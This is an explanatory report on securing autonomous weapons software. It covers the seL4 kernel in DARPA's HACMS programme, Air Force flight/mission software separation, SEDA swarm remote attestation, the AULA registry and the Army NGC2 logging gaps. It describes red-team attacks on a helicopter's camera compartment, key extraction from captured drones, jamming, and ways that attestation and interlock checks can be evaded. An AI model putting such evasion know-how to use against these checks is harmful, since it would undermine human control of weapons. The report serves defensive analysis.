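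A designer could give the firing interlock the only token for the firing circuit and allow the autonomy software only to send messages to the interlock. A fault in the autonomy software could then affect its own memory and the messages waiting for the interlock, but not the circuit. Engineers would still have to verify the interlock and its handling of bad messages, but they could leave the autonomy software out of that proof. Designers of nuclear weapons also wanted to reduce what they had to verify when they barred the equipment between the console and the strong link from storing the unique signal.

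The kernel took a lot of work for its size. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that designing and coding its 8,700 lines took 2 person-years, and the proofs took another 18. A comparable kernel without proofs took 6 person-years, so the verified one took about 3.3 times as much effort. They also estimate that the highest level of conventional security certification would have taken more than 45.9 person-years for the same amount of code. The group was assessing its own product, and the certification figure comes from a general cost model, so the comparison with the other kernel is more convincing.

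At the same rate of about 480 lines per person-year, a million lines of autonomy software would need some 2,000 person-years of proof. The figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways. But nobody has to repeat the kernel's proof for every vehicle. Klein and colleagues estimate that the remaining proof for a system that suits the approach would take one person weeks. This is a strong argument for using the same kernel in many vehicles, despite the risk that they would all share any flaw in it.

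### The quadcopter and the Little Bird

The air side of the programme used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which had an open design and was available to any researcher in the programme. Boeing's engineers, who alone had access to the helicopter, then applied the tools to it. This arrangement tested whether engineers who are not specialists in proof could use the methods, as they would need to if defence companies were to adopt them. A parallel team worked on ground vehicles, including a robot and an autonomous heavy truck, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page.

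Both aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran equipment such as the camera. On the original Little Bird, the mission computer ran one large program on the Linux operating system, so nothing reliable separated the camera software from the software that handled commands.

Boeing's engineers changed this in stages. They first moved the whole program, unaltered, into a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) on top of seL4. This added no protection in itself, but it let them split the program into compartments with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the parts that handled communications, cryptography and mission management as small components that did not need Linux. The camera software stayed in Linux, in its own compartment, and the engineers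 treated it as untrustworthy.

Commands from the ground could reach the flight computer only through components that checked their authenticity. The camera software could influence the flight only by sending its results to the mission manager, which checked the data before using them.

Proofs covered only part of the software. The engineers wrote the new components in a programming language that rules out some common causes of crashes but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. The networking component was ordinary code. Klein and colleagues accept that the camera compartment probably had security flaws, and their design did not depend on finding them.

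### What the testers could and could not affect

DARPA hired a "red team" of professional security testers to attack the vehicles throughout the programme. Boeing had designed the original Little Bird helicopter to be safe in accidents but not to resist attack, and in 2013 the team broke in and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. This result gave DARPA a baseline for judging the changes.

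After the engineers had rebuilt key parts of the software, the red team had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its computers than a real attacker could expect. According to Fisher, quoted in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the red team could not break out of their part of the system or disrupt its operation in any way.

The most demanding trial took place in February 2017, when the Little Bird flew an autonomous mission around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The red team had all the code and documentation and could see all external communications. The organisers also gave it complete control of the camera compartment, to simulate a successful earlier attack on the camera software. A second attack came from malicious software that had entered the aircraft during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the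 helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a much larger group of hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to take over the quadcopter too.

The testers' failure is much more informative because they were given the code and a compartment of their own. A team that starts with nothing may spend all its time looking for a way in, and its failure would show little about what happens after someone gets in. Given the comparison with 2013, it is also unlikely that the testers were simply incompetent.

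Still, six weeks of failed attempts don't give the probability of a break-in, because the attempts weren't independent. Hackers try whatever seems promising, and another team might have other ideas. The trials are better understood as a search for mistakes in the assumptions behind the proofs, which is one of the purposes Klein and colleagues give for them. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article calls the software "unhackable", which is too strong.

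The trials also protected the helicopter's flight specifically, and the Little Bird could fly home without trusting the camera that the red team controlled. An armed drone usually has to rely on its camera to identify a target. In the trials, an attacker in the camera compartment could at worst send false data through the permitted channel, and the mission manager could reject data that made no sense, but a false but plausible picture of a tank would be much harder to reject.

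### Assumptions behind the proofs

The seL4 proofs apply only if the hardware works as its makers describe. A failing memory chip or a flaw in the processor's design can break the isolation between compartments even if the code is correct. A physical switch in the firing circuit, like those used in nuclear weapons, would not depend on the processor.

The specification must also be right. One possible requirement is that a drone boat's autonomy software must never move the boat while its lock is closed. By Katrina Manson's account of the June 2025 accident, the boat probably met this requirement, because an operator's mistaken message had opened the lock. A proof that the software met the requirement would have succeeded without preventing the towboat from capsizing. A better requirement would have mentioned the towline, but only someone who had thought of that danger would have written it.

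The verification was incomplete when Klein and colleagues wrote. The proof that seL4 starts up in the right configuration covered a precise model of the start-up program rather than its code, and only an informal argument still connected the kernel's proofs to the overall security of the aircraft. The complete proof, down to the machine instructions, applied to one family of processors. The researchers left radio jamming out of their analysis of the quadcopter and assumed that nobody could guess its cryptographic keys.

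Isolation alone would not have corrected the false "safe" display in the example of the drone over the valley, because a proof about memory does not ensure that designers connected the operator's screen to the component that controls the firing circuit. A proof also applies only to one exact version of the software, and operators would have to confirm separately that a distant drone is running that version.

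None of these proofs shows whether a weapon has chosen the right target. If the operator has given the release and the drone is inside its area, the firing interlock will close the circuit, as specified, even when the drone is aiming at an ambulance. Engineers can define "inside the area" with coordinates, but nobody has defined "lawful target" in terms of what a camera records.

### Mission software sold separately

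The US Air Force is now separating flight software from mission software on aircraft that will carry missiles. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take general instructions from the fighters' pilots. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026).

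The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assigns "flight autonomy", the software that performs the primary flight functions, to the aircraft's manufacturer. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, described it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". "Mission autonomy" software covers tactics and the mission as a whole, and can come from another company. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, defines how the two connect.

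In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had validated the standard on both aircraft. The YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick software from RTX's Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind. On 24 February the YFQ-44A completed a set of tests under Hivemind, switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice, repeated the tests and landed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported.

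The flight software kept the aircraft under control while one company's mission software handed over to another's, which is good evidence that the interface works. A handover in flight is harder than a change on the ground. The arrangement also makes one company, the aircraft's manufacturer, responsible for integrating the mission software, according to the Air Force's slides.

#### What to check again after a swap

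If the YFQ-44A's flight software rejects every command that would stall or overstress the aircraft, whichever program sends it, the Air Force can replace Hivemind with Sidekick without repeating the trials of stalls and structural limits. The reduced testing could encourage the Air Force to install software fixes sooner.

Much of the remaining work is at the boundary between the two programs. Testers need to confirm that each message means the same thing in both, for example whether a height is measured from the ground or from sea level. They need to examine the changeover, including whether an order from the old software can still take effect after the new software has taken control. They also need to test how the new software responds to a lost link, a restart and an order to stand down. These responses can create new combined states, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons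 requires testers to identify.

Flight safety may also depend partly on the mission software. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the aircraft, compared the mission software to a student pilot and listed avoiding other aircraft among the basics it must master. If the mission software helps avoid other aircraft, replacing it can make a collision more likely even though the flight software has not changed.

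Target recognition and tactics need complete retesting because the swap replaces them. The people flying alongside also have to adapt. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects to learn over time how changes in mission software affect the uncrewed aircraft and the pilot directing it, and how to train aircrews for those changes.

Control over firing is the most important item on this list. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched a missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Lattice received the target data, and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition, an investor site that relays reporting from Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to the site, the Air Force allows only a human operator to release weapons. The account has no details on which software enforces this. If the lockout is part of the mission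 software, each swap replaces it along with the program it is supposed to restrain. If the lockout is outside the mission software, it would stay in place, and testers would mainly have to show that the new program cannot get around it.

#### How strong is the separation?

The Air Force has grown more confident in describing the standard's benefits. In its 2025 slides, it claimed that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness. When it published the standard in July 2026, it promised updates "without impacting airworthiness" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*). In the slides, it did claim "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components, but for a companion standard on sensors and other mission equipment.

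The published evidence from February mostly concerns portability. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that the standard worked with different aircraft and suppliers, and that this prevents dependence on a single company. It mentions no security test and no deliberate failure of the mission software. An interface that works with well-behaved programs may still fail to stop a hostile one, and no public evidence establishes separation as strong as that tested in HACMS.

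The separation may still be strong. Flight and mission software could run on separate computers with a simple link between them, which might protect the aircraft well without seL4. The Air Force may also have tested the separation with attacks in secret, and it has good reasons not to publish any weaknesses it found. But DARPA announced both the access it gave its testers and the result without helping anyone break into a helicopter, and the Air Force could do the same.

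Separation also does not make the flight software correct. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was therefore in the flight software, on the trusted side of the boundary. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's coverage of the February flights had explained that suppliers could update their mission software freely because the flight software was "already settled". General Atomics had to change its software after the crash, and any such change to the flight software means rechecking the mission software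 against it.

Making software easy to swap could also spread mistakes faster. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the standard, advertises moving mission software between aircraft in hours rather than months, and sending new behaviour to the whole uncrewed fleet at once. Updating every aircraft together would be valuable if an enemy had found a weakness in the old software, but for routine updates it would be safer to start with a few.

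Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reports that Helfrich said in late September 2026 that the Air Force was close to choosing its mission software. The Air Force could still make evidence of isolation a condition of the contract.

### From the Little Bird to a fielded weapon

DARPA (2025) presents HACMS as part of a wider, continuing effort to bring formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, into military systems. It reports that the programme's tools are publicly available and have reached parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries. This is progress, but adopting the tools does not by itself prove anything about a particular weapon.

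DARPA's current PROVERS programme works with software closer to that on combat aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2025), which leads one of the programme's teams, ran its unmodified mission software for groups of drones in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a multi-drone surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. In its slides, the company claims guaranteed isolation and control over everything that enters or leaves the virtual machine.

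This result suggests that a supplier can put existing autonomy software on a verified kernel without rewriting it, which removes one of the main practical objections. Boeing's engineers began converting the Little Bird in a similar way, by moving a whole program into one virtual machine. The amount of protection depends on what runs outside the virtual machine and whether the channels between the two are narrow enough. Collins also makes Sidekick, but the simulation does not show that the version on the YFQ-42A runs on seL4.

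No known public demonstration from 2025 or 2026 shows such a proof protecting the firing controls of a weapon in service. A useful next trial would repeat the 2017 flight with a combat aircraft and an inert missile. The red team would get full control of the mission software, and the Air Force would publish whether the team could disturb the flight or release the missile without an operator's authorisation.

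## Checking a whole swarm's software remotely: SEDA and its successors

A proof covers one exact version of a program, so a unit that relies on the proof needs to know whether each of its drones is running that version. A maintenance crew can compare hashes in the hangar, but a faulty update or an intruder may change the software later. Remote attestation repeats the comparison from a distance, but the drone has to report on itself, so a drone running malicious software could send the approved hash.

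### How one device proves what it is running

Remote attestation relies on a small protected part of the device that the rest of its software cannot alter. A check has four steps:

1. The checker sends the drone a fresh random number, N.
2. The protected part hashes the drone's software, which gives a code c′.
3. The protected part signs N and c′ together, using a private key that no other software on the drone can read.
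4. The checker verifies the signature, confirms that N is the number it sent, and compares c′ with the code of the approved version.

Without the random number, an intruder could record a good answer, change the software and send the old answer again.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the participants standard names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. The device being checked is the Attester, the checker is the Verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the Relying Party. A Reference Value Provider supplies the approved code, and an Endorser, such as the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the device's protected part. For a drone unit, a test office might supply the approved code, a server at headquarters might do the checking, and the commander's console might refuse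 to arm any drone that failed.

Separating the Verifier from the Relying Party lets an ally rely on a "pass" without seeing the software. The ally then depends on the Verifier's honesty and the judgment of whoever approved the code.

A drone could also use attestation to check a control console before accepting its commands. The RFC describes a similar use, in which dangerous industrial equipment accepts commands only from devices in an acceptable state. Checking the console would strengthen operator registration, because a register of terminals, such as Ukraine's for Starlink, can identify which terminal is connecting but not what software it is running.

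### SEDA: one answer from many devices

Checking drones one at a time is practical for six but slow for a thousand. In 2015 Asokan, Brasser and colleagues presented SEDA, which they believed was the first attestation protocol for large swarms.

Before deployment, the operator gives each device its keys and a signed certificate containing the code of its approved software. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange certificates and set up a secret key that only they share.

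To start a check, the Verifier sends a random number to any one device. That device requests results from its neighbours, which request results from theirs, so the requests spread through the swarm as a tree. Each device responds only to the first neighbour that sends it a request, so it cannot be counted twice. The devices at the ends of the branches reply first. Each parent compares its children's codes with the certificates it has stored, adds up the results from below, and sends up the total number of devices that passed and the total number that took part. The device at the top signs the final totals along with its own code.

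In a swarm of s devices, the Verifier accepts the result only if the top device's signature and code are correct and

devices that passed = devices that took part = s − 1.

The Verifier doesn't need to know the swarm's device types or software versions. Asokan and colleagues had outsourced factory maintenance in mind, but this property would also suit a coalition whose members keep their software secret from one another.

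### The test hardware and the simulations

Asokan and colleagues built SEDA on two research designs for very small processors. SMART runs at 8 MHz and keeps the attestation program and signing key in read-only memory, with a circuit that releases the key only to that program. TrustLite runs at 24 MHz and uses programmable rules for the same purpose. Neither design was available as a manufactured chip. The hardware is this modest because of cost. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) notes that adding a dedicated security chip would make a small device more expensive.

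Most devices protect their messages with authentication codes computed from keys shared with their neighbours. Only the top device makes a digital signature, which takes far longer to compute. The last two rows below apply the SEDA formulas to a tree in which each parent has two children.

| Task | SMART, 8 MHz | TrustLite, 24 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| One authentication code | 48 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
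| One digital signature | 56.9 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| All the work of a device with one parent and two children | 0.61 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| All the work of the top device | 57.4 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

Asokan and colleagues estimated the signature time for SMART from the time it takes to compute an authentication code. By that estimate, if every SMART device in a swarm signed its own answer, each would need almost a minute of computing, which is why SEDA uses only one signature per check.

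The researchers then simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000,000 devices arranged in chains, stars, and trees with 2, 4, 8, or 12 children per parent. Each radio link had a delay of 20 milliseconds. In trees, the running time grew with the logarithm of the number of devices, because devices on the same level work in parallel. In chains and stars, it grew in proportion to the number of devices. More children make a tree shallower but give each parent more answers to check, so the best number of children depends on swarm size. It was two for 10 or 100 devices and four for 1,000 or 10,000.

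For a binary tree with ten levels, the SEDA formula gives at most about 62 seconds of computing on SMART and 0.4 seconds on TrustLite, plus transmission time. The formula has no separate term for hashing the software. That may matter little for a sensor with a tiny program, but a drone's software can be much larger.

### A swarm of 1,023 drones

Suppose 1,023 drones form a binary tree with ten levels, from one drone at the top to 512 at the bottom. Measuring a drone's software takes 0.5 seconds, sending a message one hop takes 0.05 seconds, and checking authentication codes takes negligible time.

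Measuring the drones one after another would take 1,023 × 0.5 ≈ 512 seconds, even without counting any travel time for the messages. Through the tree, the request travels down nine hops, the drones measure themselves in parallel, and the answers travel up nine hops:

(9 × 0.05) + 0.5 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.4 seconds.

A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in 512 seconds but only 42 metres in 1.4 seconds. Roughly doubling the swarm adds one level to the tree and a tenth of a second to the check, so checking a little over a million drones in twenty levels would take 2.4 seconds. The check time depends more on the network's shape than on its size. If the 1,023 drones were connected in a single line, the check would take about 103 seconds.

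### Drones that move or drop out

SEDA assumes that every device stays connected and that the network's layout does not change during a check. The whole swarm can move together, so a formation in steady flight might satisfy this assumption for 1.4 seconds. Drones dodging fire or flying behind hills would often violate it.

If a drone drops out after passing on the request, its parent eventually stops waiting and loses the answers of every drone below it. In the example, a drone has eight others below it on average, but each of the two drones just under the top has 510. Asokan and colleagues suggest keeping the original tree and sending messages between parent and child by whatever route is available, which increases radio traffic. A later protocol, SANA, uses signatures that anyone can check, but *PADS* (2018) notes that SANA still needs full connectivity and puts a heavy load on simple devices.

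Another solution is to stop requiring the swarm to answer all at once. With *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure themselves, and a verifier can collect the results later. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes a design in which the swarm checks itself at intervals, using loosely synchronised clocks, and the verifier can get a snapshot from any device. This would suit a commander who can reach only whichever drone is in range. The disadvantage is that the results are older. If the drones measure themselves every ten minutes, a report may describe software that an intruder replaced nine minutes ago.

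Jamming is a harder problem. Asokan and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication from their security model, reasoning that an attacker usually wants to go unnoticed. That is reasonable for malware in a factory, but an army has no need to hide its jamming.

### A captured drone

SEDA's security argument assumes that attackers may change a device's software but never touch its hardware. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for military drones. An enemy who extracts the keys from one captured drone can forge its result and those of every drone below it in the tree. In the example, capturing one of the two drones just under the top would let the enemy forge results for 511 drones, including the captured one.

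The SEDA paper proposes, as one remedy, that both the parent and the grandparent check each device. A single captured drone then cannot forge its neighbours' answers, but two captured drones that are neighbours still could. The extra checks also add time and radio traffic.

Another remedy is to check for absent drones, on the assumption that an enemy needs some minimum time to take a drone apart and that the drone cannot answer during that time. *slimIoT* (2018) describes two protocols that build on this idea. DARPA (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks, unrelated to the Pentagon agency) combines SEDA-style attestation with absence detection. SCAPI gives all devices shared keys that a leader updates periodically, and a drone being taken apart would presumably miss an update.

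In combat, however, drones go silent for many ordinary reasons. If extracting the keys takes ten minutes and the swarm distrusts any drone that is silent for five, six minutes of jamming would make every affected drone look captured. A longer limit would avoid these false alarms but might give the enemy enough time to extract the keys. PADS also notes that the DARPA protocol keeps most of SEDA's limitations in networks that change. The remedies for movement and capture therefore conflict, because a protocol that tolerates drones coming and going has more trouble noticing one that the enemy captured.

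### One total for the whole swarm

SEDA's basic protocol reports a total for the whole swarm, and a single missing drone makes the check fail. If each of the 1,023 drones is reachable 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them will be reachable in only about 36 per cent of checks (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). Nearly two-thirds of checks would fail even if no one had tampered with anything. A commander who sees failures that often will probably start ignoring them.

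The total also doesn't identify the drone that failed. SEDA can add the identities of failed devices to its reports, but this makes the messages longer, so Asokan and colleagues recommend it for small swarms or when few failures are expected. ERASMUS describes a scale of detail, introduced with the earlier protocol LISA, that runs from a single yes or no for the swarm to the state of every device and a map of the network. For weapons, individual results are probably worth the extra radio traffic, because without them an operator may have to ground a thousand drones over one bad update.

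SEDA also treats an unreachable device as compromised, on the grounds that neither is working correctly. This is a sensible default for sensors, but an armed drone behind a hill may be working perfectly and still be searching for targets. Its operator needs to see "no answer" and "wrong software" as separate results, because they call for different responses.

Sampling can shorten the check but makes this problem worse. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9 per cent gives an estimate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. By the usual formula for sample sizes, the same precision in a swarm of 1,023 would require checking about 925 drones. Sampling can measure the general condition of a large fleet, but a 9 per cent sample would miss a single hijacked drone, which might attack its own side, 91 per cent of the time.

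### Between the check and the shot

A swarm that passes its check at take-off may not find a target for forty minutes. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a checker can only limit the age of the evidence it accepts.

The random number shows only that the device signed its answer recently. The device may have measured its software much earlier, for example at start-up, and stored the result. A drone that started at noon could therefore give a freshly signed answer at one o'clock about the program it loaded at noon. To check the program running now, the protected part has to measure it again.

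A stricter design would allow firing only after a recent pass. If the interlock requires a result from headquarters no more than five seconds old, an intruder has very little time to act, but anyone who jams the link also disarms the drone. Instead, the interlock could check the autonomy software on board, just before closing the firing circuit. This needs no radio link and reduces the gap to roughly the time the measurement takes, which is half a second in the example. That delay would be a problem in a last-second defence against a missile but acceptable for most other attacks.

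Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device if it stops receiving fresh proof that the device is healthy. This helps against malware that blocks repairs. But restarting a device in flight can cause the problem the check is meant to detect, as it did with the drone over the valley.

### Approved software in the wrong safety state

That drone would also have passed an ordinary attestation check after the restart. It was running the approved software, so its hash would have matched, yet it was armed while the operator's screen showed "safe". A hash of the program does not cover values that change as the program runs, such as the current mode or the last order received, so two drones with identical software can be in opposite safety states.

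Attestation can cover the safety state if designers include it. The RFC allows evidence about a device's operational status and configuration as well as its software. A drone could sign a message containing the random number, the hash of each program, the mode of the autonomy software and the position of the firing switch. The protected part would have to read the switch through its own sensor. If it got the position from the autonomy software, the signature would only authenticate that software's report. With this design, the operator could have seen that the communications program was in "safe" while the firing circuit was still live.

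An intruder may also be able to make approved code run in an order its programmers never intended, without changing the stored program. The hash still matches after such an attack. Asokan and colleagues leave detecting such attacks in swarms to future work.

### Models that keep learning

Comparing a drone's software with an approved hash works only if the software stays the same. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which change when a drone learns in the field. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. The Verifier can detect the change, but not whether it made the drone better at recognising tanks or made it mistake ambulances for tanks.

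Birkholz and colleagues allow a Verifier to accept any value within a range. This works for a temperature or a battery voltage but not for a hash. A list of approved hashes works if the developer issues only a few versions. But if 1,000 drones each learn from their own flights, there will soon be 1,000 different models, and nobody will have tested most of them.

The simplest solution is to freeze the model during a mission. The drones can record what they encounter, and the developer can use the recordings to train a new version, test it and issue a new approved code. SEDA already supports this kind of update, since a device can send its neighbours a new certificate signed by the operator. Freezing the model makes the swarm adapt more slowly, perhaps taking days to respond to an enemy that changes tactics within hours. This is a military disadvantage, but it ensures that someone can test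 a model before it chooses targets.

Large models also take longer to hash. At 500 megabytes per second, a 4-gigabyte model takes eight seconds, which would lengthen the check of the 1,023 drones from 1.4 seconds to almost nine.

### AULA: registering a weapon with its model

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes connecting these technical checks to legal authority through the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register AI systems and link each one to a legally responsible person or organisation. For weapons, it would register each autonomous system together with the state of its model, and tie the weapon's legal review to that registered state. International law requires countries to review new weapons before using them, and a model that changes after the review may no longer be the one the reviewers examined.

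The register would record whether a model is fixed, versioned or attested, and the system would compare the weapon with its registered state at set verification events. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking the weapon's authority to act, and a hardware stop would enforce the revocation. If the weapon was out of contact, its authority would end at the limits on area, time and target type that its commander had set before launch.

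Withdrawing permission after an unexplained change is a good rule, because nobody has to work out in the middle of a mission whether the change was harmful. But the rule depends on what counts as "unauthorised". If a commander authorises learning within certain limits, someone still has to determine whether the new model stays within them, which the hash cannot show. AULA would also compare a system's conduct with an expected pattern, which might catch a harmful change, but only after the weapon had started to behave differently.

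AULA also leaves a gap between check and use, because it would detect a change only at the next verification event. Blycha and colleagues accept that a weapon without communications operates from its last snapshot of the rules. The proposal allows for narrowing a system's permissions instead of revoking them, which would often be safer than a sudden stop. A drone might lose its ability to fire but still be able to navigate and return home.

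AULA is still at an early stage. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without it, but have not yet published the results. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They cite a provisional patent application for the enforcement hardware, but have not yet written a formal specification or a model of the threats it must withstand.

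There is no known public test of AULA, SEDA or the later swarm protocols on a weapon. The evidence for SEDA comes from two processor designs slower than those in most modern drones, and from simulations that did not include radio jamming or the capture of devices.

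## The US Army's command platform and its missing user logs

Remote attestation can confirm which software a weapon is running, but not who used that software to choose a target. To establish that, the command system must limit what each user can do and log what each user did. The prototype of the US Army's new command platform did neither in early September 2025, according to an internal Army memo. Ten days after the memo's date, soldiers used the prototype to fire a howitzer.

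The Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace separate systems for intelligence, artillery, supplies and other work. Soldiers will use applications that all draw on the same data.

### Four layers

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, divides the platform into four layers and lists the Army's fiscal year 2026 funding request for each.

| Layer | Function | Request |
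|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools soldiers use, such as maps and artillery software | $215 million |
| Data | Information that the applications share | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Computers and storage, in the cloud and in the field | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | $1,742 million |

Suppose a drone films a tank. The transport layer carries the video and the infrastructure layer stores it. The data layer makes the tank's position available to other applications, and an artillery application turns the position into a mission for a gun. A secure radio protects only part of this route, and it will still transmit the wrong coordinates if someone enters them in the artillery application.

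Limits on users and logs of their actions belong mostly in the application and data layers, which account for about 11 per cent of the request. This small share suggests that money was not the main obstacle to keeping a log. It doesn't mean that the Army neglected these layers, because hardware is expensive.

In July 2025 Anduril won a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) lists Microsoft and the data company Palantir among Anduril's partners. A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, began work on a different data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

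### How a target reaches a gun

Under the older procedure, a target passes through four groups of people before a howitzer fires, as Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) explains:

1. A strike cell checks targets from the Army's intelligence system.
2. A second cell manages the airspace and chooses the type of weapon.
3. A fire control element chooses the artillery unit.
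4. The unit's fire direction cell handles the mission for the gun.

The target may drive away while these groups pass data along. The gun crew is in danger too, since artillery in Ukraine has to move within seven or eight minutes of firing to avoid being hit. NGC2's artillery application, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), speeds up the handovers. But each handover gives someone a chance to notice a mistake, and may leave a separate record of what that person received.

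The 4th Infantry Division first fired with AXS on 15 September 2025. *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the software arrived on a Sunday night, and that soldiers trained on it the next day and fired live that afternoon. Anduril later counted 26 live howitzer missions during the exercise. Officials told Breaking Defense that they were validating the system rather than stressing it. A few days earlier, the old artillery software, which dates from 1995, had delayed soldiers by more than two hours because of a problem with the way it counts days.

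In November the division added software that recognised targets in drone video. Major General Patrick Ellis explained in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that soldiers had trained it to treat old vehicles on the range as tanks, and that recognising one generated a fire mission. An industry account, ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), emphasises that people reviewed and authorised actions at every stage. Investigators would need user logs to check such a claim after a real strike.

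The same AI models then compared images from before and after the strike to confirm a hit. The comparison helps in deciding whether to fire again, but it is weak evidence that the strike hit the right target. A model that mistakes a bus for a tank before the strike may repeat the error when it confirms the hit.

Soldiers have since used the platform with longer-range weapons, firing HIMARS rockets as well as howitzers with the second prototype in February 2026, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). ASDNews (2026) describes another exercise in which a special operations unit identified a target, Anduril's Lattice software suggested responses, and a commander chose one. The target was then sent digitally to a Marine HIMARS unit. Nobody had to retype anything, which removes a common source of errors but also means that a wrong coordinate at the start can reach the launcher without anyone handling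 it on the way.

#### Lattice as counter-drone fire control

The Army also chose Lattice to direct weapons against drones, in a programme separate from NGC2, as Ames (2025) announced that October in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*. Unmanned Airspace's *US Army selects Anduril for IBCS-M programme* reports that Lattice, which the Navy had also tried on its drone boats, will let one operator manage several incoming drones at once and will automate parts of fire control.

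In a seven-day trial in Arizona, Lattice connected to a previously undisclosed sensor and weapon within hours. This speed is valuable when the enemy changes its drones every few weeks, but a few hours is not enough time to test a new weapon in every safety state.

User logs may matter even more here than for howitzers. Several people load, aim and fire a howitzer, and all of them can testify afterwards. If one operator supervises automated fire against five drones, investigators have one witness, who may have looked at each target for only a few seconds.

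### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed the memo. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether to accept a system's security risk. Chiulli wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing" and told the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk", because an adversary might gain lasting, undetected access. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a warning about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

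The memo doesn't describe a wrongful strike, but a hypothetical one helps explain its findings. A drone operator marks a tank at a crossroads. Twenty minutes later, a howitzer hits a clinic 800 metres away. The gun crew's notes show that they fired at the coordinates they received, so the error happened between the drone and the gun.

#### Open access

Any authorised user of the platform could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. It had a form of operator registration, but this controlled only who could enter.

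Role-based access control limits each user to the actions that a job requires. For the artillery application, the rules might look like this:

| Role | Mark a target | Change its coordinates | Approve a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Yes | Only before approval | No |
| Targeting officer | Yes | Yes, but the strike then needs new approval | No |
| Commander | No | No | Yes |
| Supply clerk | No | No | No |

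Suppose 2,000 people use the platform and 40 have roles that let them change coordinates. After the strike on the clinic, investigators could start with those 40, whereas with open access they might have to consider all 2,000. Open access would also have left the commander with no assurance before the strike that only trained people could change the target's data.

This may overstate the danger. The published parts of the memo concern access to applications and data, and don't show that a supply clerk could have changed a target or approved a strike. The artillery application may have had its own checks.

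#### No user logs

The platform did not log users' actions. Even if investigators had used roles to narrow the search to 40 people, they would have had to rely on what those people remembered and were willing to admit.

A useful log entry would record, for example, that a particular account changed the target's coordinates at 2.06 p.m. The account's owner could then say whether the change was a typing error or was ordered, or deny having been at the screen. Without such an entry, a mistake and sabotage can look identical.

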